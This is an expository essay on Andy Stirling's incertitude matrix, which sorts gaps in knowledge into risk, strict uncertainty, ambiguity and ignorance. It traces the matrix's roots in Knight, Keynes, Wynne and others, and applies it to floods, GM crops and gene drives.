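# Stirling's incertitude matrix of risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

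## The two questions behind the four states of knowledge

The incertitude matrix is a two-by-two table that classifies gaps in knowledge about a hazard. Andy Stirling, a professor in the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex, developed it in the late 1990s. Its two questions are how well people know what could happen and how well they know the probability of each outcome. The answers give four states of knowledge, which Stirling calls risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance. He uses "incertitude" for all kinds of incomplete knowledge. He argues that probabilistic risk assessment, the standard tool of regulators, suits only the state of risk, and that the other three need different methods. Most of his cases come from chemicals, energy and genetically modified (GM) crops. By 2016 he also included artificial intelligence among the technologies whose prospects are harder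 to predict than the surprises of the past.

*Keep it complex*, Stirling's article in the journal Nature in December 2010, draws on his experience of committees that helped to set standards for toxic substances. It describes expert groups spending hours negotiating a single interpretation when it would often have been more accurate to record why the members differed. Even experts who admitted to uncertainty tended to turn it into a measured "risk", partly because governments want advice that looks definitive. The economist Frank Knight had separated measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921, but Stirling complained that advisers repeatedly failed to maintain the distinction in practice, and that decision-makers then heard neither the dissenting views nor any warning that they might be surprised.

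In the same article, Stirling still accepts risk assessment for consumer products in normal use, road and airline safety statistics, and the epidemiology of familiar diseases.

### Building the matrix

A conventional risk assessment needs two inputs: a list of possible outcomes, each with a size, and a probability for each outcome. The assessor multiplies size by probability and adds up the results. Stirling treats each input as something that people may know well or badly, which gives four combinations. The grid therefore follows from the ordinary definition of risk. In *Ciencia, precaución y evaluación de riesgos* (2009), the Spanish translation of a 2007 journal article, Stirling says this makes the scheme hard to refute. His reasoning supports the number of cells, but deciding what belongs in each one takes more argument.

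An insurer pricing cover against burst pipes has thousands of past claims, which show how often pipes burst and what the repairs cost. This is a case of risk, the state in which people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities well enough to calculate with them. In *Opening Up Scientific Incertitude*, a set of slides for a symposium in Tokyo, Stirling (2012) lists engineered components, closed deterministic systems, and frequent incidents in familiar contexts as typical settings for risk.

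Now suppose a river runs past the end of the garden. The owner can list the possible outcomes: no flood, a flooded cellar or a ruined ground floor. But developers have paved over the fields upstream since most of the flood records began, and two competent hydrologists with different models will give different odds. The owner faces strict uncertainty, in which people can list the outcomes but nothing justifies a single set of probabilities. Stirling usually calls this just "uncertainty", but he uses the longer phrase in the summary of *Uncertainty* (2024), a chapter on environmental appraisal. In the Tokyo slides he associates this state with open, changing systems, rare events and human behaviour.

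Under ambiguity, people disagree about which outcomes matter, how to describe them, or whether they are good or bad, even for events that have already happened. For example, when neighbours cut down a tall beech on a boundary, one household may gain light while another loses its shade and birds. Everyone knows the tree came down, so the disagreement is about whether this did harm, not about probability. Stirling's main public example is GM crops. In *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012), he argues that much of the controversy has little to do with the likelihood of some agreed harm. For some people "harm" means damage to human health, while others have in mind damage to ecological integrity or rural livelihoods, or corporate control of intellectual property.

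The last example is a refrigerator in 1965 that runs on a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), a gas that engineers favoured because it seemed inert. Its owner cannot even underestimate the probability of damage to the ozone layer, because nobody has identified that damage as a possible outcome. In this state, ignorance, people can fully characterise neither the outcomes nor the probabilities, so surprise is possible. *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (Stirling, 2016) lists "mad cow disease" (BSE) and hormone-disrupting chemicals alongside the ozone layer. In each case the mechanism of harm was unexpected, and assessors lacked even the categories they needed for a calculation. Stirling notes that surprises can also be pleasant. The Tokyo slides include "wilful blinkers" under ignorance, which extends the state to things that people could have found if they had chosen to look.

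The table below shows the matrix with the axes from the 2010 Nature version. It lists the methods that Stirling assigns to each state in the text of that article and in the Tokyo slides.

| | Knowledge about outcomes unproblematic | Knowledge about outcomes problematic |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge about probabilities unproblematic** | **Risk:** probabilistic risk assessment; aggregated probabilities; optimisation algorithms; decision trees; Delphi and foresight exercises; predictive modelling | **Ambiguity:** multi-criteria mapping; Q-method; interactive modelling; scenario workshops and backcasting; participatory deliberation; dissensus methods; democratic procedures |
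| **Knowledge about probabilities problematic** | **Strict uncertainty:** interval analysis; sensitivity testing; scenario analysis; decision rules; uncertainty factors; rules on the burden of evidence and the onus of persuasion | **Ignorance:** monitoring; civic research; reversibility; flexibility; diversity; resilience and adaptability; evidentiary presumptions |

In a Delphi exercise, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's answers in between, which tends to bring their answers closer together. Interval analysis uses a range instead of a single number in a calculation, and sensitivity testing shows how much changing an assumption changes the result. In Q-method, participants sort a set of statements, and researchers use statistics to find the viewpoints they share. Backcasting starts from a future that people want and works back to the steps that would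 lead there. In multi-criteria mapping interviews, each participant scores and weights options by their own criteria, and the researchers display the differences.

The entries under ignorance look odd beside the others, because reversibility and diversity are properties of a course of action rather than methods of study. That makes some sense, since researchers can't list what nobody has thought of, but a choice that people can undo will do them less harm when something unforeseen happens.

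According to the Nature article, the methods outside the risk cell all discourage a single definitive answer. Otherwise, the sorting of methods into cells is fairly loose. Stirling placed scenarios under strict uncertainty in Nature and again in January 2012, but under ambiguity in Tokyo that August. Either placement is defensible, because a scenario can vary the odds or the account of what is at stake.

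### From "no basis" to "problematic"

Around 2001 Stirling labelled the outcomes axis "well-defined" or "poorly-defined" and the probabilities axis "some basis" or "no basis". By 2007 he had replaced both pairs with "unproblematic" and "problematic", and he kept those words in Nature. The new labels change what a person claims by putting a hazard in a cell.

To say there is "no basis" for probabilities is a strong claim, and a single relevant observation is enough to overturn it. It also conflicts with the Bayesian view of probability as a degree of belief. *Towards inclusive social appraisal* (Stirling, Hayes and Delborne, 2018), a paper on the governance of synthetic biology, reports the Bayesian position that subjective probability is in principle an adequate way to represent gaps in knowledge, and the only coherent way to compare options whose outcomes are uncertain. Calling probabilities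 "problematic" is a weaker claim and much easier to defend, since it allows that the owner of the riverside house and each hydrologist may well have a hunch about the flood. Stirling grants in the 2012 bioscience paper that people can assign subjective probabilities under strict uncertainty, and denies only that doing so can yield one objective value.

It also fits badly with a remark that Stirling cites in several papers. He credits the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti with saying that, under strict uncertainty, probabilities "do not exist". De Finetti meant this of all probabilities, including the probability that a coin lands heads, because he thought they were only degrees of belief. The remark therefore can't distinguish one cell of the matrix from another, and de Finetti's view supports the Bayesian side.

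On the outcomes axis, the label "problematic" covers cases where people define an outcome clearly but in incompatible ways, for which Stirling borrows the phrase "contradictory certainties". In the quarrel over the beech, each household knows exactly what it gained or lost, but their definitions conflict. The older label, "poorly-defined", did not cover such cases because it suggests a vagueness that better drafting would fix.

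The new labels also shift attention from the evidence to the people who hold it. Stirling writes in the bioscience paper that anyone can be more or less confident in their knowledge along each axis, and that how people regard a body of knowledge is "inherently subjective". In the blog post *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, Stirling states more bluntly that uncertainty is a state of knowledge, not a condition of the world. Two people can therefore put the same hazard in different cells without either being wrong.

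An assessor who feels sure of her figures is, in her own judgement, in the state of risk, and may keep calculating. Yet in the 2007 article Stirling calls it irrational and unscientific to force a single risk figure onto the other three states, which implies that people can put a hazard in the wrong state. He can hold both views only if confidence has to be tested against reasons, such as a rival model that fits the same data equally well, and the axis labels do not supply those reasons.

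### One hazard, several states

All four examples came from one house, which is how Stirling means the matrix to work. He describes the states as ideal types that typically occur together. In the 2016 paper, he calls the scheme "not a taxonomy, but a heuristic distinction between different aspects of incertitude". It prompts the user to look at a hazard four times, asking each time what kind of knowledge is missing, rather than assign the hazard to a single class.

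Each cell therefore holds one aspect of a hazard. For example, asking whether we have defensible odds for water in a particular cellar is better than asking whether flooding is a risk or an uncertainty, because the narrower question can be answered. This also means that methods from different cells can be used together. Stirling says that the methods for the other states can supplement risk assessment. An insurer can use statistics to price cover for the pipes while the council argues about the river.

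The caveat also limits Stirling's claim that risk methods simply do not apply outside the risk cell. He and his colleagues write that some ignorance will always accompany a new technology, and he warns in the Nature article that unforeseen possibilities can undermine probabilities even in familiar fields. If so, hardly any real hazard lies wholly in the risk cell. His claim is sound for particular aspects of a hazard, but applied to whole hazards it would rule out the road safety statistics that he accepts.

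### Telling strict uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance apart

Under strict uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes well enough but lack probabilities for them. Stirling's 2007 article gives the examples of carcinogenicity and flood damage, where the harm in question is known. Under ignorance, the list is missing an outcome. A problem can move from ignorance to uncertainty as people learn. For example, once chemists had worked out how CFCs could destroy ozone, people could add that harm to the list, and debate turned to how much ozone would be lost and how soon.

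Stirling, Hayes and Delborne define ambiguity as "being open to more than one interpretation". Unlike uncertainty, it does not go away with waiting. The owner's uncertainty about this year's flood ends when the river rises or fails to rise, but the neighbours still disagree about the beech twelve months after it came down. More data may sharpen such a dispute without settling it, because people often disagree about how much weight to give injury against illness, harm to workers against harm to the public, or people now against people later.

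Reading the grid too literally also blurs the line between ambiguity and ignorance. Ambiguity occupies the cell where outcomes are problematic but probabilities are not. This can happen when an event is certain and only its meaning is disputed, as with the felled tree. Many objections to GM crops combine a disputed harm with unknown odds, so the axes place them at the bottom right, under ignorance, even though every party can say exactly what it fears. "Problematic" evidently means "disputed" in the top row of the matrix and "partly unknown" in the bottom row. Stirling's written definitions are clearer than his diagram, because he specifies that under ignorance the relevant factors are at least partly unknown as well as contestable. By those definitions, the GM case is both strict uncertainty and ambiguity, and whether it also involves ignorance is a separate question.

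Other fields use the same words for different things. *Aging and wisdom*, a review of how age changes people's decisions, explains that in decision theory a choice is "ambiguous" when nobody knows the objective probability of an outcome. Smith and Stern (2011), writing on climate policy, use "ambiguity" to mean Knightian uncertainty. Both mean what Stirling calls uncertainty. Specialists who collect probability estimates from experts use "ambiguity" to mean the vagueness of words such as "negligible", and try to remove that vagueness by careful questioning.

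Stirling worries that regulators who recognise only risk have no name for anything else. He does not much mind which labels people choose, but he prefers "incertitude" as the term for all four states because, as he explains in *Uncertainty in Environmental Studies* (2018), specialist uses of "uncertainty" can blur crucial differences. An economist's finding about "ambiguity aversion", for instance, concerns people's dislike of unknown odds, so it applies to the house by the river but not to the beech.

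## Earlier distinctions, from Knight and Keynes to post-normal science

Stirling combined earlier distinctions to make the matrix. He lists nine thinkers beside it in the Tokyo slides, from Socrates and Lao Tzu to the sociologist of science Brian Wynne, but doesn't say what he took from each. Economists had distinguished risk from strict uncertainty by 1921. Ignorance and ambiguity came mainly from people who studied technology and public policy in the 1980s. Wynne also had his own category, indeterminacy, which has no cell in the matrix.

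### Knight and the missing class of cases

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, wanted to explain why profit exists. Perfect competition ought to drive prices down to costs, and he argued that chance alone does not keep prices above costs. A firm that knows how often a loss occurs can spread it over many ventures and count it as a fixed cost. The firm need not foresee the result of any single venture, Knight wrote, if "all the alternative possibilities are known" and it can find the probability of each. These two conditions match the two questions of Stirling's matrix, which came more than seventy-five years later, but Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty concerns only the question about probabilities.

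Knight sorted cases by how alike they are. Throws of a perfect die differ only by chance, so anyone can calculate the odds of a six. Buildings differ in many ways, so an insurer has to count how many burn. A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge a factory must rely on judgement, because there are hardly any similar decisions to count. Knight later reserved the word "risk" for cases like the dice and the fires, and "uncertainty" for cases like the factory.

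Knight drew the line between risk and uncertainty less sharply than many people who cite him. He held that cases range by degrees from a uniform group of fire hazards to a unique judgement, and that neither extreme occurs in practice. He also observed that a manufacturer will form an opinion about the chance of being right, and that whether the uncertainty can be measured makes no practical difference to someone who treats a decision as a one-off. Bayesians, who reject the distinction, could cite these observations in support. Stirling's later label for probabilities, "problematic", fits Knight's gradations better than his earlier one, "no basis".

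For Knight, the difference between risk and uncertainty begins to matter when people can pool cases. An insurer can spread the loss from one burst pipe across thousands of houses, but a manufacturer with one factory has nothing to pool. Knight was writing about business, where people who judge badly usually bear the loss. He noted that society leaves production to producers on the theory that people foresee better when the results affect them. Regulators of toxic substances mostly judge harms to other people, so Stirling could adopt Knight's distinction but not his remedies.

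Knight also hinted in the book at what Stirling would later call ignorance. After listing five ways in which people differ in dealing with uncertainty, he added a further factor "for completeness": events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement.

### Keynes on probabilities without numbers

In *A Treatise on Probability*, published the same year, John Maynard Keynes treated probability as the degree of belief that a given body of evidence makes reasonable. The book's third chapter opens with the common assumption that every probability is measurable, which Keynes says he will have to "limit, not extend". In one of his examples, a walker sees a high barometer and black clouds. The walker may have no rational basis for judging whether rain is more likely than not, let alone by how much.

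In a review of Keynes's theory, the philosopher C. D. Broad (1922) described probabilities as lying along different courses, which sometimes cross. People can directly compare two probabilities on the same course, and they can sometimes compare probabilities on different courses through a point where the courses cross. Otherwise they cannot rank them. Even when people can rank probabilities on a single course, they may not be able to give them numbers.

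Lloyd's of London will insure almost anything, but this does not show that almost any probability can be given a number. Keynes, quoted in Ha-Duong's (2012) *Review of risk and uncertainty concepts for climate change assessments*, points out that an underwriter only needs a premium higher than the probable loss. The premium therefore gives an upper limit on the probability, not its exact value. In Ha-Duong's numerical example, if a rational gambler pays 30 euros for a ticket that may win 100, then sells it for 50, an observer learns only that the gambler put the chance of winning somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. Later mathematicians developed ways of calculating with such ranges, and interval analysis, one of Stirling's methods for strict uncertainty, rests on the same idea.

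Keynes also separated the probability of a conclusion from the amount of evidence behind it, which he called the weight of the argument. Two hydrologists may both put the chance of a flood at one in fifty, one after studying a century of records and the other on a hunch. The first estimate has more weight. This distinction is the closest Keynes comes to Stirling's question about probabilities, which is how good the knowledge behind them is, rather than how likely the flood is.

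By 1937 Keynes sounded more sweeping. He contrasted roulette with the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. For the last three, he wrote, there was no scientific basis for any calculable probability: "We simply do not know." He added that people who have to act do their best to overlook this awkward fact. Stirling later made much the same complaint about expert committees. The "no basis" on Stirling's early axis also resembles Keynes's wording, though Stirling may not have taken it from him.

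The economist Sheila Dow (2016) argues in *Uncertainty: A Diagrammatic Treatment* that this passage misled readers for decades. It encouraged an all-or-nothing view, in which people either have a numerical probability or know nothing, whereas Keynes's *Treatise* allows for degrees of uncertainty. For Keynes, she explains, numerical probabilities are usually unavailable because economies change their structure and people invent things, so nobody can list all the possible events and assign probabilities to them.

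On this reading, problems with outcomes cause problems with probabilities, whereas Stirling asks about the two separately. Keynes seems to be right when an outcome is missing from the list. The probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to one, so if an unlisted outcome has some chance of happening, the probabilities given to the listed ones are too high. The top right cell of the matrix can therefore hold disputed outcomes, like the felled beech, but not missing ones.

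### Surprise and ignorance

The British economist G. L. S. Shackle disliked probabilities for a related reason. They must add up to one, so anyone who thinks of a new possibility has to lower the probabilities of the old ones. From the 1940s he proposed asking instead how surprised a person would be if an outcome happened, from not at all to as much as possible. Many rival outcomes can have zero surprise at the same time. The owner of the riverside house might be equally unsurprised by a dry winter and a flooded cellar. If the owner then realised that the sewer could back up, neither answer would have to change.

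Shackle also distinguished "counter-expected" events, which a person had considered and dismissed, from "unexpected" events, which had never occurred to them. A flood that someone had dismissed as impossible would be counter-expected. Ozone damage from refrigerators was unexpected in 1965, and it falls under what Stirling calls ignorance.

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, made ignorance a category for decision-makers in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Decision theorists already had rules for choosing without probabilities, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But that rule requires a complete list of outcomes, since the worst one could otherwise be missing. Collingridge thought new technologies regularly leave people without such a list. While a technology is young, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do.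 By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. He concluded that people should prefer decisions they can reverse, and Stirling's entries under ignorance follow him.

Scientific advisers do not always accept that they should address ignorance. *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle* (Wynne, 2019) reproduces an exchange from a 2001 public meeting in London. A member of a British government commission on biotechnology asked the chair of the committee advising on releases of GM organisms whether people could reasonably worry about "unknown unknowns". The chair asked which ones, and said he could not respond unless somebody specified them. When asked whether the committee should at least warn ministers that such unknowns might exist, he refused, because scientists could not proceed on "imaginings from some fevered brow".

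The chair's objection was reasonable, because no committee can test for an unspecified hazard and a minister learns nothing from a warning that applies equally to every product. Wynne replies that the warning applies more to some products than to others. Nobody can measure ignorance, but he expects more of it where companies rush immature research to market. The committee could have told ministers this without naming a hazard.

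Michael Smithson, an Australian psychologist, treated ignorance as a subject in its own right in *Ignorance and Uncertainty* (1989). According to Bammer and Smithson, in *Uncertainty and Risk*, the book described a change in attitude, from trying to eliminate or absorb uncertainty to learning to cope with it and manage it. Smithson uses "ignorance" much more broadly than Stirling does, to cover uncertainty as well as matters that people treat as irrelevant or taboo. Stirling picks up this idea that people sometimes produce their own ignorance when he includes "wilful blinkers" under ignorance.

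Bammer and Smithson give an example from drug policy. They write that until fairly recently people widely believed that all users of illegal drugs came from dysfunctional homes, and that this belief collapsed only when ordinary parents spoke out. They class this as an unknown unknown, which people can recognise only in retrospect. But the parents presumably knew about their own children all along. Researchers and officials lacked this knowledge, which is a good argument for the civic research that Stirling lists under ignorance.

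### Certainties that conflict

None of these writers supplied Stirling's category of ambiguity. One source for it was a 1985 study of deforestation in the Himalayas by Michael Thompson and Michael Warburton. Estimates of how much wood people burned and how fast the forests grew differed so widely that the forests could have been either disappearing or growing faster than people burned the wood. Yet each organisation involved was confident in its own figures and its own account of what the problem was. Thompson and Warburton called this "contradictory certainties".

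Stirling adopted the phrase to describe ambiguity, though the Himalayan case is only partly an example of it, because much of the dispute was about quantities, which better measurement could in principle have settled. Drug policy is a clearer example. Bammer and Smithson point out that people can treat drug use as a crime, as a medical condition, or as a reason to ask why the law bans some drugs at all. Each approach gives a different account of the harm. Governments can try several at once, but they still have to divide the money between police and clinics, and they cannot settle that division by surveying drug users.

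### What Wynne meant by indeterminacy

*Uncertainty and environmental learning* (Wynne 1992), published in *Global Environmental Change*, set out the scheme closest to Stirling's. It had four categories: risk, uncertainty, ignorance and indeterminacy. Looking back in 2019, Wynne defined the first three much as Stirling does, and said that Stirling had "elaborated and improved" the distinctions. Stirling's list differs from Wynne's original only in having ambiguity in place of indeterminacy, and by 2019 Wynne had added ambiguities to his own list.

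Indeterminacy has two parts. The first is that real-world causal chains are open, so outcomes depend on things nobody controls, including how people will behave. Wynne had studied the herbicide 2,4,5-T, which British government advisers judged safe if workers used it as directed. Farm and forestry workers replied that conditions on the job often made this impossible. Even if the toxicology was perfect, the verdict could still be wrong, because it depended on workers following the directions, which laboratories could not guarantee.

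The other part is that scientists forget the conditions on which their knowledge rests, and apply it where those conditions don't hold. Wynne gives the example of the ozone hole, which British scientists reported in 1985. NASA had missed it in more precise satellite data because its software treated such large changes in ozone as errors. The satellite record was reliable only while ozone stayed within the range the programmers expected.

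Stirling keeps some of this by placing open systems and human behaviour under strict uncertainty, but his grid omits Wynne's warning about the risk cell. The insurer's figures on burst pipes hold only while householders heat their homes in winter. If fuel prices double and people turn the heating off, thousands of past claims become a poor guide to future ones. It would be worth adding the question of what has to stay the same for the statistics to hold, since neither axis prompts a confident insurer to ask it.

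A deeper mismatch arises because Stirling insists that incertitude is a state of knowledge and not a condition of the world. Whether farm workers will follow the instructions next summer is unsettled, not just unknown, because it depends partly on what employers and regulators do in the meantime. A classification of what people know therefore has no obvious place for it.

Stirling mentions indeterminacy in the Tokyo slides, in a separate list of the limits of knowledge. There he explains it as meaning that effective knowledge does not rule out surprise, which is closer to ignorance than to Wynne's idea. Another item, "intractability", is closer to Wynne's idea and has Wynne's name beside it. It means that commitments based on present knowledge, such as dependence on nuclear power, increase people's exposure to what they do not know.

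### Post-normal science and the size of the stakes

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, two philosophers of science, were working on a different scheme at about the same time. They argued that ordinary scientific practice breaks down on some policy questions. *What is Uncertainty and Why Does it Matter?* (Scoones, 2019) lists the conditions under which they thought this happens as uncertain circumstances, disputed values, high stakes and urgent decisions. *Environmental Context* summarises Ravetz's argument that researchers can usually choose problems they expect to solve, but that public pressure and other outside forces impose policy problems on them. Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed "post-normal science", in which an "extended peer community" that includes affected people as well as specialists helps to judge the quality of the evidence.

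Their diagram has system uncertainty on one axis and decision stakes on the other. Applied science, in which experts use standard methods, lies near the corner where both are low. The next band is what they call professional consultancy, in which a surgeon or engineer adds skilled judgement to the science. The outermost band is post-normal science, which a problem can reach by being high on either axis.

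If the two hydrologists disagree about the odds of a flood and only the owner's cellar is at risk, the problem falls under professional consultancy on this diagram, and the owner should hire a good engineer. If a nuclear power station stood on the same bend of the river, the hydrologists would know the same things about the flood, but the higher stakes would move the problem into the post-normal band. In Stirling's matrix, the odds of the flood are a case of strict uncertainty in both situations.

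Stakes give a reason to widen the circle of reviewers, but Stirling's matrix has no axis for them. Funtowicz and Ravetz include stakes in their diagram and count conflicts of value as part of them. However, they put every gap in knowledge on one scale, from minor technical error to ignorance. A committee would learn from their diagram that it needs outside reviewers, but not whether to ask them about probabilities, values or overlooked hazards. In a 1992 article, Wynne objected to a single scale running from risk to ignorance. He thought that the different kinds of gap in knowledge occur together in the same problem, and that ignorance becomes apparent when people rely heavily on their knowledge being right. Stirling's advice to examine one hazard under all four headings is closer to Wynne's view on this point.

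### Translating other vocabularies

Decision theorists' use of "ambiguity" for unknown odds goes back to a thought experiment that the American economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whether they are betting on red or on black. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring the first urn for red implies that red has less than an even chance in the second, and preferring it for black implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to one.

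Ellsberg called the missing information about the unknown urn "ambiguity", which in the matrix is strict uncertainty. Later experimenters kept his meaning. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* explains that they usually describe an ambiguous probability to their subjects as a range, such as 0.2 to 0.5. When one expert says 0.2 and another says 0.5, they call this "conflict" and treat it as a separate condition. Several studies have found that people like conflict even less than a vague range that the experts agree on. Conflict also counts as strict uncertainty in the matrix.

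Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, argued that this research had neglected ambiguity in the outcomes. In two experiments, they showed people samples that included ambiguous outcomes and found that the usual aversion was no weaker. Their work is closer to Stirling's other axis, but it still concerns unclear information rather than disagreement about what counts as harm.

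Li, Taeihagh and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies*, cite Stirling and list his four states, but they define both ambiguity and uncertainty as situations where people agree on the outcomes but don't know their probabilities. A reader who relied on their summary would have two names for strict uncertainty and none for the dispute over the beech.

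Risk managers use "ambiguity" differently. In *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, Kutej and Rass (2026) apply it to vague concepts and multiple interpretations. They class it as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced with better data or models, rather than aleatory uncertainty, the random variation that would remain even with full information. Stirling would object that data cannot settle a conflict of values. Like him, though, they treat ignorance as a separate category, in which analysts cannot give even a plausible range.

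Ha-Duong uses "deep uncertainty" narrowly, for a known list of outcomes with imprecise probabilities. The RAND Corporation researchers who popularised the term also applied it to cases where the parties cannot agree on how to value the outcomes, so their usage includes ambiguity. "Radical uncertainty", in Dow's account, is uncertainty that no amount of information could remove, whereas economists who follow Ellsberg assume that the missing probability exists and could be found. "Unknown unknowns" usually means ignorance, but Dow notes that the related term "black swan" can refer either to an event that nobody imagined or to one that people thought very improbable.

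| Term | Where readers will meet it | What it means there | Nearest equivalent in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Decision theory, economics and psychology, following Ellsberg | Clear outcomes with unknown or vague probabilities | **Strict uncertainty** |
| Ambiguity | Risk management | Vague concepts or several interpretations | Ambiguity if people mean different harms; otherwise a problem of wording |
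| Knightian uncertainty | Economics | No group of similar cases from which to measure a probability | Strict uncertainty |
| Conflict | Psychology | Experts give different probabilities for the same event | Strict uncertainty |
| Deep uncertainty | Climate and long-term policy | Imprecise or disputed probabilities; in the wider sense, disputed values too | Strict uncertainty; in the wider sense, ambiguity as well |
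| Radical or fundamental uncertainty | Keynesian economics | Probabilities that no further information could supply | Strict uncertainty, and ignorance where the list of outcomes is open |
| Unknown unknowns, incompleteness | Politics, climate research | Outcomes missing from the list | Ignorance |
| Black swan | Finance | A severe event that people had not imagined or had thought very improbable | Ignorance if nobody had imagined it; otherwise risk or strict uncertainty |
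| Epistemic uncertainty | Engineering and risk management | Lack of knowledge that research could reduce | Mostly strict uncertainty |
| Aleatory uncertainty | Engineering and risk management | Random variation that remains even with full information | Risk, if people know the probabilities |
| Ignorance | Smithson's work | Every kind of missing or neglected knowledge | Incertitude as a whole |
| Contradictory certainties | Policy studies | Confident but incompatible accounts of a problem | Ambiguity |
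| Indeterminacy | Wynne's work | Open causal chains and forgotten conditions | No cell; partly strict uncertainty and ignorance |

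## Deciding which state a problem is in

In Stirling (2003), in *The Precautionary Approach to Risk Appraisal*, a discussion paper for Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, floods appear in two cells of the matrix. Routine floods are under risk, and floods under climate change are under strict uncertainty. An assessor therefore has to place separate questions, not whole hazards, and Stirling's definitions suggest a procedure for doing so:

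1. Split the hazard into questions. Each should concern one kind of harm, to a stated group or part of nature, over a stated period.
2. Ask whether the people affected agree on what the outcomes are and whether they are harmful. If they would still disagree after seeing exactly what happened, the question involves ambiguity.
3. Ask whether the list of outcomes is complete. Specific reasons to suspect a gap point to ignorance.
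4. Ask whether counted frequencies, or a model that has passed tests, support a single set of probabilities. If they do, and steps 2 and 3 raised no problem, this is a case of risk. If competent people can defend different sets, it involves strict uncertainty.
5. Write down who disagrees with the placement, why, and what evidence would change it.
6. Start again when knowledge or circumstances change.

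A problem can be in more than one state. Analysts consider outcomes before probabilities because "the chance that this crop harms the countryside" has no single value until people decide whether fewer weeds would count as harm.

After splitting a problem into separate questions, the assessor should also ask step 3 about the hazard as a whole, because a missing outcome belongs to none of those questions. Assessing each question separately can also lead the assessor to overlook combined effects, for example when two chemicals are harmless alone but not together. In its guidance, RECIPES, an EU-funded project on precaution and innovation, advises assessors to include cumulative and combined exposures when they do not understand the causes well.

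In step 4, agreement among experts is not enough, since five hydrologists may agree only because they all use the same model. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a scale from climate research that rates confidence by both the quality of the evidence and expert agreement.

Disagreement between studies also doesn't show which cell of the matrix a problem belongs in. Stirling's 2003 paper cites 63 studies of the environmental and health costs of eight ways of generating electricity. Results for a single technology differed by several orders of magnitude, and the ranges overlapped too much to rank the technologies. Stirling treats this as ambiguity, but studies can differ in the accident rates they assume as well as in how they value harms. The assessor has to find the assumption that causes the difference.

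| State | Signs that point to it | Evidence that would move a question out |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk** | Many similar past cases; forecasts that have proved accurate; stable conditions | A change in those conditions, an equally good rival model, or a harm missing from the list |
| **Strict uncertainty** | An agreed harm, but few comparable cases; a new or changing system; probabilities that rest on opinion | Enough comparable observations, or a model whose forecasts pass tests |
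| **Ambiguity** | People describe or value the harm differently; the dispute would survive a perfect forecast | Agreement among those affected about what to protect, or proof that the dispute was about facts |
| **Ignorance** | Novelty; effects that spread, last or resist reversal; tests that cover few kinds of harm; unexplained observations | Discovery of the missing outcome, which usually moves the question to strict uncertainty |

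### Screening cases before a full appraisal

A regulator with thousands of products to assess cannot investigate each one fully. In the 2016 paper on precaution, Stirling therefore starts with a screening step. Stakeholders discuss each case using detailed criteria, and the regulator assigns it, or separate aspects of it, to one of three processes. Familiar hazards go to ordinary risk assessment. Ambiguous cases go to participatory appraisal, in which affected people help to decide what matters. Cases that need a wider investigation go to precautionary appraisal, which also examines alternatives and claimed benefits.

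Stirling offers this screening as an answer to the worry that precaution would be disproportionate, imposing slow, expensive inquiries on minor hazards. Only the cases it picks out go through those inquiries. He argues that the system as a whole remains precautionary even when it sends a case to ordinary risk assessment, because every case is screened first.

The screening addresses the complaint that precaution treats every product alike. Stirling concedes that wider appraisal makes immediate and visible demands on money and time. Whether those demands would be proportionate depends on how many cases the screening picks out and how often it is wrong.

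An earlier version of the screening, by Renn, Stirling and Müller-Herold (2004), in *The precautionary principle*, has more specific criteria. The regulator asks four questions in order:

- Is the threat definitely serious, for instance because a chemical causes cancer or builds up in living things? If so, the regulator presumes that it should prevent the harm, unless there is an overriding reason not to.
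- Is it scientifically uncertain, because the product is novel or the available data and models do not fit it? Such threats go to precautionary appraisal.
- Is it complex or large in scale, with cumulative causes or long delays? Outside specialists then carry out an extended risk assessment.
- Is it ambiguous, with signs such as political mobilisation, conflict between institutions or an unfair distribution of harm? It then goes to a public discussion.

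Agency staff give everything else a standard risk assessment. Different aspects of a threat can follow different routes at once, and the regulator can reassign them later.

Renn and his co-authors count ignorance as part of scientific uncertainty, so failing to tell strict uncertainty from ignorance matters little at this stage. Their signs of ambiguity are less satisfactory, because most are signs of public conflict. A noisy campaign can produce these signs over a trivial matter, and a disputed harm may go unreported if the people suffering it have no lobby. Asking affected people directly, as in step 2, would catch more of these unreported harms.

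### Gene drives, one question at a time

A gene drive is a genetic change that organisms pass to more than the usual half of their offspring. Researchers hope to alter or suppress a whole population of pests or disease carriers by releasing a few modified individuals. In theory, some drives could spread through a malaria mosquito's entire range across sub-Saharan Africa. Stirling and colleagues discuss gene drives alongside the four states in their 2018 paper but don't assign particular questions to cells of the matrix. An assessor could find most of what they need to make those assignments in the paper's analysis.

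How often caged mosquitoes pass on the genetic change is a question of risk, because a laboratory can breed thousands of them and count how many offspring inherit it. This classification holds only if the answer is applied just to caged mosquitoes.

Predicting how many people would catch malaria after a release is a problem of strict uncertainty. Stirling and colleagues say that losses to human health are fairly easy to define, so the outcome is not in dispute. But a new technology has little or no operating record, so assessors have to start from expert opinion.

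Whether it would matter if the mosquito disappeared is a question that falls under ambiguity, because the paper describes ecological loss as more ambiguous and dependent on values. Whether a gene drive is the right response to malaria also falls under ambiguity. The company Oxitec met immediate opposition when it proposed releasing engineered sterile mosquitoes in the Florida Keys. Stirling and colleagues attribute such opposition to a failure to involve the public in deciding whether there is a problem that merits a new technology.

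The last question, what else a release might do, comes under ignorance.

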